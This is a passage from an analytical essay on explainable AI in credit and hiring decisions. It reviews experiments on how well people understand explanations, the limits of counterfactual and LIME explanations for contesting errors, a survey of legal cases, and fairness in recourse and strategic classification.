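Although many explanations are charts, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people with higher graph literacy scored slightly worse on information the explanations stated outright (a correlation of −0.20). Graph literacy had no significant relationship with the overall score.

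Knowledge of AI doesn't reliably help either. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports an experiment in which German HR managers saw different explanations of a recruiting system's recommendations. Counterfactual explanations and summaries of the system's criteria either didn't change the managers' understanding or reduced it, particularly among those with low or medium AI literacy. Only a plain list of additional important features improved understanding overall. Managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, yet they understood less, possibly because they were overconfident. This matters for human review because an employer may well choose its most AI-literate manager as the reviewer.

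A case study in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) suggests how knowledge of AI can mislead people. It compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 crowdworkers who had no programming knowledge. Both groups watched robots carry out the same actions with different explanations, one of which was just a column of unlabelled numbers. Both trusted the numbers too much. The students associated them with logical thinking even when they couldn't fully make sense of them, while the crowdworkers took their confusion as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

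Enjoying hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, doesn't seem to matter much. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan applications with various kinds of AI help. People with high and low need for cognition did about equally well and reported similar mental effort. *Explaining Models* (2019), an experiment on how fair people find predictions of reoffending, also found that the trait made no difference.

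Education is the only one of these characteristics that clearly helps people understand explanations, and the evidence for this comes mainly from one study of 199 people.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People are fairly good at reading what an explanation states but bad at noticing what it leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested this with 316 people on the research platform Prolific, who looked at decisions on raising credit card limits. Some saw a bar chart showing how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Others saw a curve showing how the score would change if one factor varied.

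The test had ten questions, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. People who had only the bar chart got 68% of the answerable questions right but recognised 29% of the unanswerable ones. People who had the curve recognised only 16%.

The bar chart, for instance, shows that a factor lowered the score but not whether the applicant should increase or reduce that factor. An American adverse action notice that gives only "length of residence" as a reason omits the same information. If people treat such notices as they treated the bar chart, many will guess the direction without realising that they are guessing.

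Participants did much better in another condition, where they first discussed two sample applicants with a chatbot built on a large language model. When the explanation on the screen didn't contain the answer to a question, the chatbot said why and showed a different explanation that did. Participants then took the test without the chatbot and recognised 66% of the unanswerable questions about the bar chart and 61% of those about the curve. Their scores on the answerable questions rose too, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often.

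But Xuan and colleagues required every participant with a chatbot to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. Someone who has just been refused a loan can ask one question or none. The statistical model doesn't include education, so it can't show whether people with less schooling gained as much.

Other chatbots have done worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) had 306 people test several ways of explaining an AI's loan predictions ("XAI" means explainable AI). Those who could question a GPT-4 agent were worse at naming the factors that most influenced the predictions than those who used a dashboard or a chatbot with fixed menus. They also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for dashboard users.

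GPT-4 is an old model, so a newer one might do better. The design probably matters too, because Xuan and colleagues built their chatbot to correct one kind of misreading and then tested people on it. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a conversation with the off-the-shelf model LLaVA-1.5 raised participants' accuracy in choosing between AI models from 36% to 44%, while accuracy in the control group fell from 36% to 32%. These changes are small compared with the differences between individual participants.

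### Do explanations make people accept wrong decisions?

The loan experiment with the GPT-4 agent also measured how people react to bad advice. Participants decided on ten loan applications by themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows what people did when they had disagreed with it:

| Explanation with the AI's advice | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right | Accuracy over all ten loans |
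|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Menu chatbot that also discussed the user's own criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. But only the second column matters to someone the AI has wrongly refused. Reviewers in the GPT-4 group who had correctly disagreed with the AI gave in about nine times out of ten.

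Explanations can help people follow good advice without helping them understand it. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable than other kinds, but made more accurate decisions with them because they relied on the AI more when it was right. People can also recognise that a system is unfair and follow it anyway. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations made participants more likely to notice that a directly biased model was unfair, yet participants treated men and women less equally in their own decisions than without explanations.

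Participants in these experiments played the lender or another decision-maker, so the results apply better to human reviewers than to rejected applicants. A rejected applicant has a strong interest in believing the software is wrong and may be harder to persuade. The results also don't show whether people with less schooling defer more.

### Fairness and the wish to contest

An explanation can teach people how an algorithm works without changing how they feel about it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, even the best interface did not change people's trust in the algorithm, and some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) tested several styles of explanation on 325 people and found that the style generally made little difference to how just a decision seemed, unless the same person could compare several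 styles.

People with less education seem to judge fairness more by the result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), they rated an algorithm much fairer when it decided in their favour, while people with more than a bachelor's degree gave nearly the same rating either way. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) also found that education influenced perceived fairness, though with only 80 participants.

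John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, found that people without higher education were less likely than those with it to want to contest a loan refusal. Pollsters from Kantar asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's AI had refused them a loan. In half of the scenarios, the AI took the applicant's gender into account, to women's disadvantage. Among people who saw a points table or a chart of the factors, 78% of those with higher education wanted to contest the sexist decision, compared with 36% of those without. When gender played no part, the shares were 47% and 32%.

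These percentages seem to come from very few people. The significance levels that John-Mathews reports for them fit groups of only about 20, whereas those for written comments fit groups of about 100. Even with groups of 20, the gap between 78% and 36% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study can't show that educated people respond more strongly to sexism in particular. Their wish to contest rose by 31 percentage points when the decision was sexist, while that of the others rose by 4. With groups this small, the margin of error on that 27-point difference is over 40 points.

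The two groups also complained in different ways. Among people without higher education, 43% of critical comments rejected the whole approach, for example by saying that a bank's decision should be more humane. The figure was 17% among people with higher education, whose other critical comments mostly disputed the calculation, for example by saying that they could afford the repayments. Specific complaints like these are harder for a bank to dismiss than general ones about machines, because a reviewer can check them.

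Counterfactual explanations made people less critical of the sexist loan decision. The explanations listed a shorter loan or a larger amount as changes that would have led to approval, and left out gender because an applicant can't change it. Only 38% of people who saw them criticised the decision, compared with 55% of those who got no explanation. The share who wanted to contest it fell from 58% to 37%, though that drop could be due to chance. John-Mathews warns that companies that choose explanations by testing them on customers will tend to pick the ones that hide discrimination best.

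The effect depends on which facts the counterfactual changes. *Explaining Models* used counterfactuals that did name race, along the lines of "he would have got a different prediction if he had been white". These made the system seem less fair, but only to people who already thought using race was wrong.

John-Mathews may also have accidentally tested whether people can spot an error. In the paper's appendix, the points table for the sexist decision gives the applicant a total of 201, and she needs more than 210 to get the loan. But the points for her details add up to 243, so she should have got it. The printed total leaves out the points for gender and seems to come from the other version of the scenario. If participants saw this table, they had proof that the refusal was wrong. Yet 51% criticised the decision and 55% wanted to contest it, slightly fewer than among people who got no explanation,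 and the paper doesn't mention anyone noticing the mistake. Most errors in real decisions are harder to find, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that even a well-understood counterfactual is an inefficient way to detect errors in the data.

### Has anyone tested the refusal letters?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that American adverse action notices are meant partly to teach consumers where their application fell short, so that they can improve it or correct errors. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites the criticism that these notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. Experiments that test how well people understand a real notice compared with a plainer version are hard to find.

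Surveys don't fill this gap. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports an October 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders, run with a card issuer. A third said that at least one decision in the past three years had felt unfair, as did nearly 60% of subprime borrowers. But the 63% figure comes from cardholders rating their own understanding of a whole process, and Cheng and colleagues' results show how far such ratings can differ from quiz scores.

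The closest test of wording concerns privacy policies. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) quizzed people on a policy, and only 11.8% of those with a high school education passed at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. Average scores were much closer, at 50–52% for everyone up to a bachelor's degree and 62% for people with a graduate degree. A high pass mark can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in pass rates. A refused applicant may face a similarly high threshold if misunderstanding one line is enough to send her to the wrong company.

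On the second attempt, the high school and associate degree groups passed more often than the graduates. This might mean that a second chance helps less educated people most. It might also be because the most capable graduates had already passed on the first attempt. The study was too small to compare education groups properly, so both patterns are only suggestive.

A large lender could cheaply run the missing experiment by randomly sending refused applicants one of two versions of the letter. It could ask each group a few questions about the reasons, and later count how many people in each group corrected their credit files.

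### The people missing from the experiments

Only five of these 16 experiments clearly report results by schooling. Three of those five measured fairness or the wish to contest. The other two, the privacy quiz and Cheng and colleagues' admissions quiz, tested comprehension, and the admissions study only compared people with and without a bachelor's degree.

People with very little education hardly appear in these samples. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited 320 people on Prolific, and only two of them had not finished high school. A study needs about 95 people in each group to detect a gap in understanding as wide as 60% versus 40%. At a rate of two in 320, a researcher would have to recruit about 15,000 participants to find 95 who had not finished high school. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) had already found that many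 earlier studies relied on Mechanical Turk workers or college students.

The usual quality checks make the samples even less representative. Xuan and colleagues admitted only people with a desktop computer and an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier tasks. John-Mathews dropped the 10% of participants who hadn't read the scenario carefully. This makes sense when comparing types of explanation, but people who skim instructions will probably skim a refusal letter too.

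The experiments therefore probably overstate how much the public understands, and comparisons between graduates and everyone else probably understate the gap between the most and least educated. However, real applicants have a stronger motive to read the letter than someone earning a few dollars for a survey, which on its own would make the experiments understate public understanding. Researchers could reach the people missing from these experiments by telephone, as Britain's ICO did.

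## Does an explanation supply what a challenge needs?

A person who understands an explanation perfectly may still not learn from it that the decision was wrong. Suppose a lender's software approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her recorded debt is at least 20, with all figures in thousands. An applicant has an income of 30 and the lender's file lists her debt as 8, so she scores 30 − 2 × 8 = 14 and the software refuses her. The lender sends her a counterfactual explanation, which is that she would have got the loan with a debt of 5. This is correct, since 30 − 2 × 5 = 20.

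In fact she owes only 4. Someone else's loan is in her file, and with the right figure she would have scored 22. The explanation covers how the software used the number 8, but not where that number came from. If she takes it as advice to pay off some debt, she is pursuing recourse when she needs to contest the decision.

She has a fair chance of noticing, because she already owes less than 5. But she might assume that the lender counts her overdraft limit as debt, and not question it further. The lender could just as correctly have told her that an income of 36 would have been enough (36 − 16 = 20), which would have given her no reason to suspect anything.

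### How software produces these explanations

Software for counterfactual explanations searches for altered versions of the applicant's recorded data that the model would approve, and reports one that differs as little as possible from the original. The result depends on how the lender measures the difference. In absolute terms, cutting her debt by 3,000 is a smaller change than raising her income by 6,000, but it is a larger change in percentage terms (37.5% compared with 20%). The choice of measure therefore determines whether this applicant gets a clue that her file is wrong, though whoever makes that choice probably doesn't realise it.

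LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from 2016, estimates how much each factor matters to a decision. It makes up many applicants similar to the real one, say with incomes between 25 and 35 thousand and debts between 6 and 10 thousand, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results and reports the weights. This lender's score is already linear, so LIME would recover the weights exactly: each extra thousand of income adds one point, and each extra thousand of debt takes off two.

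The inventors of LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a short condition that almost guarantees the decision. To find one, the software again makes up similar applicants and looks for a condition under which nearly all of them get the same result. Among the made-up applicants above, "income of at most 30" is an anchor because even an income of 30 with a debt of only 6 gives a score of 18. "Debt of at least 8" is also an anchor because even an income of 35 then gives only 19.

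All five of these statements are correct, but only two conflict with what the applicant knows about herself:

| What the lender tells her | Conflict with what she knows? |
|---|---|
| A debt of 5 would have been enough | Yes, she owes 4 |
| An income of 36 would have been enough | No |
| LIME: income adds 1 point per thousand, debt takes off 2 | No |
| Anchor: applicants like you with a debt of at least 8 fail | Yes, she owes 4 |
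| Anchor: applicants like you with an income of at most 30 fail | No |

A lender that preferred not to hear from her could truthfully send one of the other three.

### An error somewhere nearby

People may get more out of an explanation by comparing it with common sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, tested this idea with mathematical proofs and an example. They trained a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions, on a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected one person's request for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made an applicant safer.

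Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and a sound rule of thumb shows only that the model makes an error in the applicant's case or a similar one, so the refusal itself may be correct. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision, and an anchor can conflict with a belief about what is reason enough to approve someone. Either conflict proves that the model decides wrongly about the applicant or somebody similar. A conflict with a LIME explanation proves only that the model's estimated probability is wrong for one of these people, which may not change any decision.

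A slightly adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. A lender wants to approve only people with a better than 50% chance of repaying, but for everyone below that line, its model's estimate is double the true chance. The lender refuses an applicant whose true chance is 20% and estimate is 40%, and approves a very similar applicant whose true chance is 26% and estimate is 52%. The first applicant can rightly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but the lender's mistake was to approve the second, whose true chance was also below 50%.

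Such conflicts may still be useful to a reviewer. They can't establish an error, but they may make one more likely, and the proof doesn't show by how much. The German example is also extreme, because the tree classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have scored 70%. Refusals by a model this inaccurate deserve suspicion whether or not the explanation is odd.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

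Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that should persuade a lender by the lender's own standards. Their simplest proposal is what-if access, in which the lender shows the applicant the data it used and lets her run the model with other figures. In the worked example, she finds the 8, proves that it should be 4, and gets a score of 22. A lender that trusts its own rule then has to approve her. She could also use what-if access to see when a correction isn't worth the trouble. If she really owed 6, the file would still be wrong, but she would score 18 and the refusal would stand.

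Wrong data are not the only possible fault, and sometimes the model itself is doubtful. Developers can usually build many models that fit the same data about equally well, and these can disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her. If the right decision is to approve, 70 of them are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

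chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Once the lender's model has refused her, 30% is no longer the minimum chance that this refusal is wrong, because if she ought to be refused, only the 30 models that would have approved her are wrong. The lender could also fairly answer that 70 of the 100 models would refuse her. An even split would be much harder to defend, because something as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training may then have settled her application.

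People can also challenge a decision with facts that the model never considered, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. For example, a student whose work was flagged by cheating-detection software can show drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra information about everyone, whereas people who appeal choose to send only what helps them. They also have to explain why it matters, since the model has no input for it. People who know what impresses a reviewer are likely to gain the most from submitting such evidence.

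Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives Europeans rights to all this evidence. Their case is strongest for the applicant's own data, because Article 15 entitles her to a copy. Article 22's right to express a point of view fits overruling evidence well. What-if access and evidence of predictive multiplicity depend on a much broader reading of the right to an explanation, which companies would contest. A bank would have to train extra models and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support a challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

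### Is a clue enough?

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote require only that the information justify reviewing a decision, not overturning it. By this lower standard, "a debt of 5 would have been enough" can be sufficient, because it gives the applicant a good reason to make the lender check. But nothing ensures that she gets this explanation rather than the one about income, so Huang and Grote also conclude that the lender should simply confirm the data with her.

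They see more value in counterfactuals for exposing discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly do not discuss. If a rejected applicant learns that the software would have offered her an interview had she been white, the explanation is strong evidence of discrimination. This is the best argument for using counterfactuals to contest decisions, but employers have little reason to volunteer such an explanation.

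Testing for discrimination can take many questions as well. The software might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept a white man with the same CV. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to be able to ask the model a limited number of questions of their own. They would limit the number because unlimited questions could let people reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

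They also want case workers to help applicants, who may not know what to ask. In one of their examples, a health model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, will suffer from chronic fatigue. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can contest the prediction only if he works out why his diet affects it.

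Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues more strongly for explanation. She bases her argument on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules and get mistakes corrected. Her main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Every application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file discrimination complaints.

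Behm had evidence but no explanation when he challenged the decision, but his father was a lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people in his position whose fathers weren't lawyers would probably have done nothing, because a layperson doesn't know what a "red" score is supposed to predict or whether it does. She concludes that decision-makers should state their rules in general terms, give their reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information.

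In the worked example, her kind of explanation works better than a counterfactual. If the lender states the whole rule, the applicant can put in her own figures, get 22, and know that something is wrong without seeing her file. Similarly, in Australia's Robodebt scheme, campaigners publicised how the government averaged yearly income over fortnights, and people with irregular work could then see why their alleged debts were wrong.

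This works less well for complicated models, because the lender can only give a simplified version of the rule. If that version disagrees with the real model for one applicant in ten, a score of 22 might just mean that she is one of those applicants.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that cases in which only an explanation would reveal a wrong decision are too rare and scattered to justify a right to one. The worked example supports their objection, since a copy of the file would have been enough. Behm's case is harder to reconcile with their objection, because his test result may have been accurate and the question was whether employers should have used it at all. People can use a copy of the file to find a false record, but to challenge a bad rule they need to know the rule and the reasons for it.

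### Who got the evidence in 168 legal cases?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 jurisdictions between 2012 and 2025. Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added cases from regulators, researchers, journalists and campaign groups. The survey included only cases where an algorithm played a material part in an adverse decision and the people affected, or their representatives, formally challenged it. Stewart counted a case as a win if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, an injunction or a regulator's finding against the defendant.

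In the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access won one of 11 (9%). Stewart describes this as two gates. People first have to obtain evidence, and then the law has to recognise their claim. Stewart illustrates the second gate with six lawsuits against online platforms. All six failed, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

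The breakdown by resources bears most directly on inequality. The wins in the last column follow from Stewart's success rates and totals:

| Who brought the case | Resolved cases | Got evidence | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 34 | 34 (100%) | 34 (100%) |
| Public interest groups, unions, academics | 55 | 51 (93%) | 50 (91%) |
| Private lawyers, or people without a lawyer | 32 | 23 (72%) | 18 (56%) |

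The last row includes all six platform cases. Without them, its success rate is 18 out of 26, or 69%. Government agencies can demand documents and choose which cases to bring, so money alone doesn't explain their perfect record. The gap is still consistent with better-resourced challengers getting evidence more easily. The table leaves out people who never found a lawyer or filed a complaint.

The contrast between 93% and 9% is much less informative than it looks. Stewart expects selection to explain much of it and doesn't claim that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. The way the survey measures access and success also creates problems.

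Stewart's test for access partly measures how strong the challengers' case was. Where access was borderline, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. People with a specific claim would be more likely to win regardless of their access.

In about ten cases, the challengers' win was itself access to information, so these cases can't show that access helps people overturn decisions. The survey counts CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although she had won only a right to information. It also counts several drivers' cases against Uber and Ola in the Netherlands as wins because the drivers got access to data.

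Losing early can also prevent plaintiffs from getting evidence. In American lawsuits, they usually get documents through discovery, which comes after the judge has let the case go ahead. Three of the 13 losses that Stewart lists as having no access were disputes between drivers and Uber or Lyft that were decided on arbitration clauses. Those drivers probably had no evidence because they had already lost the right to go to court.

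The same point casts doubt on Stewart's listing of the six platform cases as having full access. American courts dismissed them early, taking the plaintiffs' account as true and finding that the law gave them no claim. The plaintiffs normally wouldn't have had discovery by then. If those six cases had no access, only 17 of the 32 cases in the table's last row had it, which makes the gap between rich and poor challengers wider. The second gate still exists, because evidence doesn't help when the law bars the claim.

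Stewart's figures also contain smaller inconsistencies. Stewart counts 11 resolved cases without access in one place and 13 in another, and the list of cases contains 14. That list shows three cases as having no access, though Stewart discusses them as losses despite access. One person did all the coding, though Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same result on access in 47 of them. The success rate without access stays below 10% on any of these counts.

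Stewart also tested whether good explanations help. Among challengers with access, those with detailed explanations won 94% of the time, the same rate as those with no explanation. But explanations could not have raised a rate that high by much. All four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access lost. That would happen about 6% of the time even if each had an even chance of winning, so it is weak evidence about how useful explanations are.

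### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right that people could use without suing. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system and could then try up to 50 altered applications. If a change that shouldn't matter made a large difference to the result, the company would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. The employer would have to explain the gap, although it wouldn't prove age discrimination.

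Unlike a counterfactual explanation, the test lets the applicant choose what to change. But the standard tests that Stewart suggests for people who don't know what to try would miss the error in the worked example. They vary things like names, address formats and the way an applicant presents her income. This lender's rule uses only the amounts of income and debt, so the tests would find no problem even though the applicant's file still contained someone else's loan. She would do better to enter her own true figures, because a single query would return 22 and show her that the lender's data must differ from hers.

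Any right to test should therefore begin with checking the recorded data and running the system on the applicant's own figures. Both steps are inexpensive and require no theory about what went wrong. Tests for hidden discrimination need more skill, and Stewart concedes that professionals may have to do many of them. Companies could also cheat by making the test version of a system behave better than the real one, so regulators would need to check that the two match.

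The best argument for such a right is that a challenge should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the other side holds all the evidence. Stewart also makes this argument, which doesn't depend on the 168 cases and would hold even if access raised success rates only a little.

### What human reviewers do

Suppose the applicant asks for human review before she has found the error. The reviewer sees an income of 30, a debt of 8 and a score of 14, and confirms the refusal. Even a careful reviewer could do this, because the refusal is correct on that record. If the applicant sends a statement showing a debt of 4, the reviewer has a reason to change the decision.

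In routine review, people rarely overrule the software. When Poland sorted unemployed people into categories by computer, clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with the help of its software. By contrast, Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most denials that people appeal.

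A higher rate of overruling on appeal wouldn't show that appeal reviewers are more independent, because appealed cases tend to be stronger and better documented. A low rate could also mean that the software is usually right, although a reviewer can't check much of a case in 1.2 seconds. To find out whether reviewers defer too much to the software, researchers need cases they know it got wrong.

In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family to compare the score with.

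By contrast, the participants in the loan experiment with the GPT-4 agent weren't professional lenders and had no other records to consult, and they usually gave in after correctly disagreeing with the AI. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but together they suggest that experience and independent information matter more than simply having a human involved.

Giving people more freedom to overrule the software doesn't always make decisions fairer. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Someone contesting such a decision has to find out how the decision-maker used the score as well as how the software produced it. Huang and Grote set these cases aside for that reason.

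Suppose two people have the same error in their files, and both receive a letter explaining that an income of 36 would have been enough. One looks for extra work. The other shows the letter to a lawyer, who requests the file, finds the debt that isn't her client's and sends the lender a bank statement. Both people understood the letter equally well, but only the second gave a reviewer a reason to reverse the refusal.

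Money should matter least when the error is in the record, because a copy is usually free and the main obstacle is knowing to ask for it. Evidence about the model is harder to get. A tenant with a housing voucher who sued the screening company SafeRent got it through discovery, according to Stewart, and the case settled for $2.275 million. Someone without a lawyer or an organisation behind them would have had little chance of reaching discovery.

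## Who gains when the rule behind a decision is disclosed?

An applicant whom a lender correctly refused has nothing to contest, but knowing the lender's rule can still help her get the loan next time. She might pay off a debt, which makes her a safer borrower. Or she might open credit cards she doesn't need so that she uses a smaller share of her available credit, which makes her look safer without making her so. Researchers call the first improvement and the second gaming. Both take time, money or know-how, so the value of disclosure varies widely between applicants, and those who lack these resources may gain nothing.

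### What recourse costs

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put a number on this, which they call the expected cost of recourse. For each person the system refuses, it takes the cheapest set of changes she could actually make that would get her approved. It then averages those costs over everyone refused:

expected cost of recourse = average over refused people of min { cost(a) : a is possible and f(x + a) = approve }

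Here x is an applicant's data, a is a change to that data and f is the decision rule. Lowering an applicant's age does not count as a possible change. For linear scoring rules, the paper also gives an upper limit on the cost. This limit is lower when changes are easy to make and when the changeable part of the score accurately predicts which refused applicants would have repaid.

Two groups can have the same approval rate but different average costs of recourse. Suppose a lender requires a score of 60 and approves five out of ten applicants in each group. The refused applicants in group A score 55, 56, 57, 58 and 59, which is 3 points short on average. Those in group B score 40, 45, 50, 52 and 53, which is 12 points short on average. If raising a score by one point also costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the average cost of recourse is 0.3 in group A and 2.4 in group B.

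In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that equalise recourse between groups while keeping their accuracy. They treat recourse as valuable separately from non-discrimination, and warn against systems that offer one group only token recourse. In the example, group B would still pay twice as much as group A even if everyone in group B were moved to within 3 points of approval.

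Changing one fact can change others. A better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets her time with her employer, and a measure that counts each change separately misses this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore use causal models. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) compares groups' opportunities instead of the effort they need to change an outcome. Its standard is that every group should have the same chance of each outcome under changed circumstances, and researchers can limit the comparison to people the system has refused.

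Recourse advice also goes out of date. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated the method of Gupta and colleagues over time. In one run, people who had been refused initially needed to raise the first of two features to get approved, but fifteen steps later they needed to lower both. Anyone still following the original advice by then would have been moving the first feature in the wrong direction.

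### When the lender expects people to adapt

A lender that discloses its rule has a reason to change it, because some applicants will game it. In strategic classification, the study of this problem, the lender chooses and announces a rule knowing that people will adjust their data if approval is worth the money or effort. The standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, assumes that the same adjustment takes everyone the same money or effort, and the lender can then defend itself almost perfectly. It can't do so when the adjustment is harder for some people than for others.

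Suppose approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score by a point again costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. People in group A will pay for up to 10 points and people in group B for up to 5. The lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is at least 60, and all the adjusting is gaming. With whole-number scores, this is what different thresholds do:

| Announced threshold | Lowest honest score that passes in A | Lowest honest score that passes in B | Mistakes |
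|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | Approves 50–59 in A and 55–59 in B |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Approves 55–59 in A |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Approves 57–59 in A, refuses 60–61 in B |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Refuses 60–64 in B |

A threshold of 70 sorts group A correctly and one of 65 sorts group B correctly, but no single threshold sorts both groups correctly. At 70, an applicant with an honest score of 62 gets the loan if she belongs to group A but not if she belongs to group B.

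Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is general. With any threshold a sensible lender would choose, the only mistakes are approving some unqualified people in the group with low costs and refusing some qualified people in the group with high costs. The result also holds with several features instead of one score, provided costs are linear.

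How the mistakes are split between the groups depends on how the cost of each extra point changes. In the example, every threshold from 65 to 70 gets five scores wrong in total. If the groups are equally large, scores are evenly spread and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lender has no reason to prefer any of these thresholds. Hu and colleagues show that if each extra point costs more than the last, and group B's costs are a fixed multiple of group A's, the lender picks the threshold that is right for group A, so all the mistakes fall on group B.

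The proofs assume that the lender must use one rule for both groups, that it knows everyone's costs, and that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. They also assume that raising a score never makes anyone a better borrower. If it did, the lender could leave its threshold at 60 and lend to everyone who reached it. Nobody would lose, though group B would still benefit less, since only people starting at 55 or above would make the effort, compared with 50 in group A.

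Even qualified people may incur a cost to get approved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to incur to pass, whether or not they would choose to do so. Suppose each group has one qualified person at every score from 60 to 79, and raising a score by one point costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. With a threshold of 65, the burden is 0.075 in group A and 0.15 in group B. With a threshold of 70, it is 0.275 and 0.55, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.075 to 0.275.

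Milli and colleagues prove that when a lender becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming, the social burden always increases. If raising a score costs one group a fixed multiple of what it costs the other, the gap between their burdens never shrinks as the threshold rises. The gap also grows when costs are equal but qualified people in one group start with lower scores. They found this second pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. But they assumed the cost of raising a score, so the data don't measure the size of the burden. They advise institutions to consider thresholds between ignoring gaming and defending fully against it.

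### When subsidies backfire

An obvious remedy is for the lender to pay part of group B's costs, say half. Both groups can then gain 10 points, and a threshold of 70 sorts everyone correctly. If the lender was already using 70, group B benefits. People starting at 61 to 64 now gain more from the loan than they spend to qualify, and those starting at 65 to 69 pay half as much as before.

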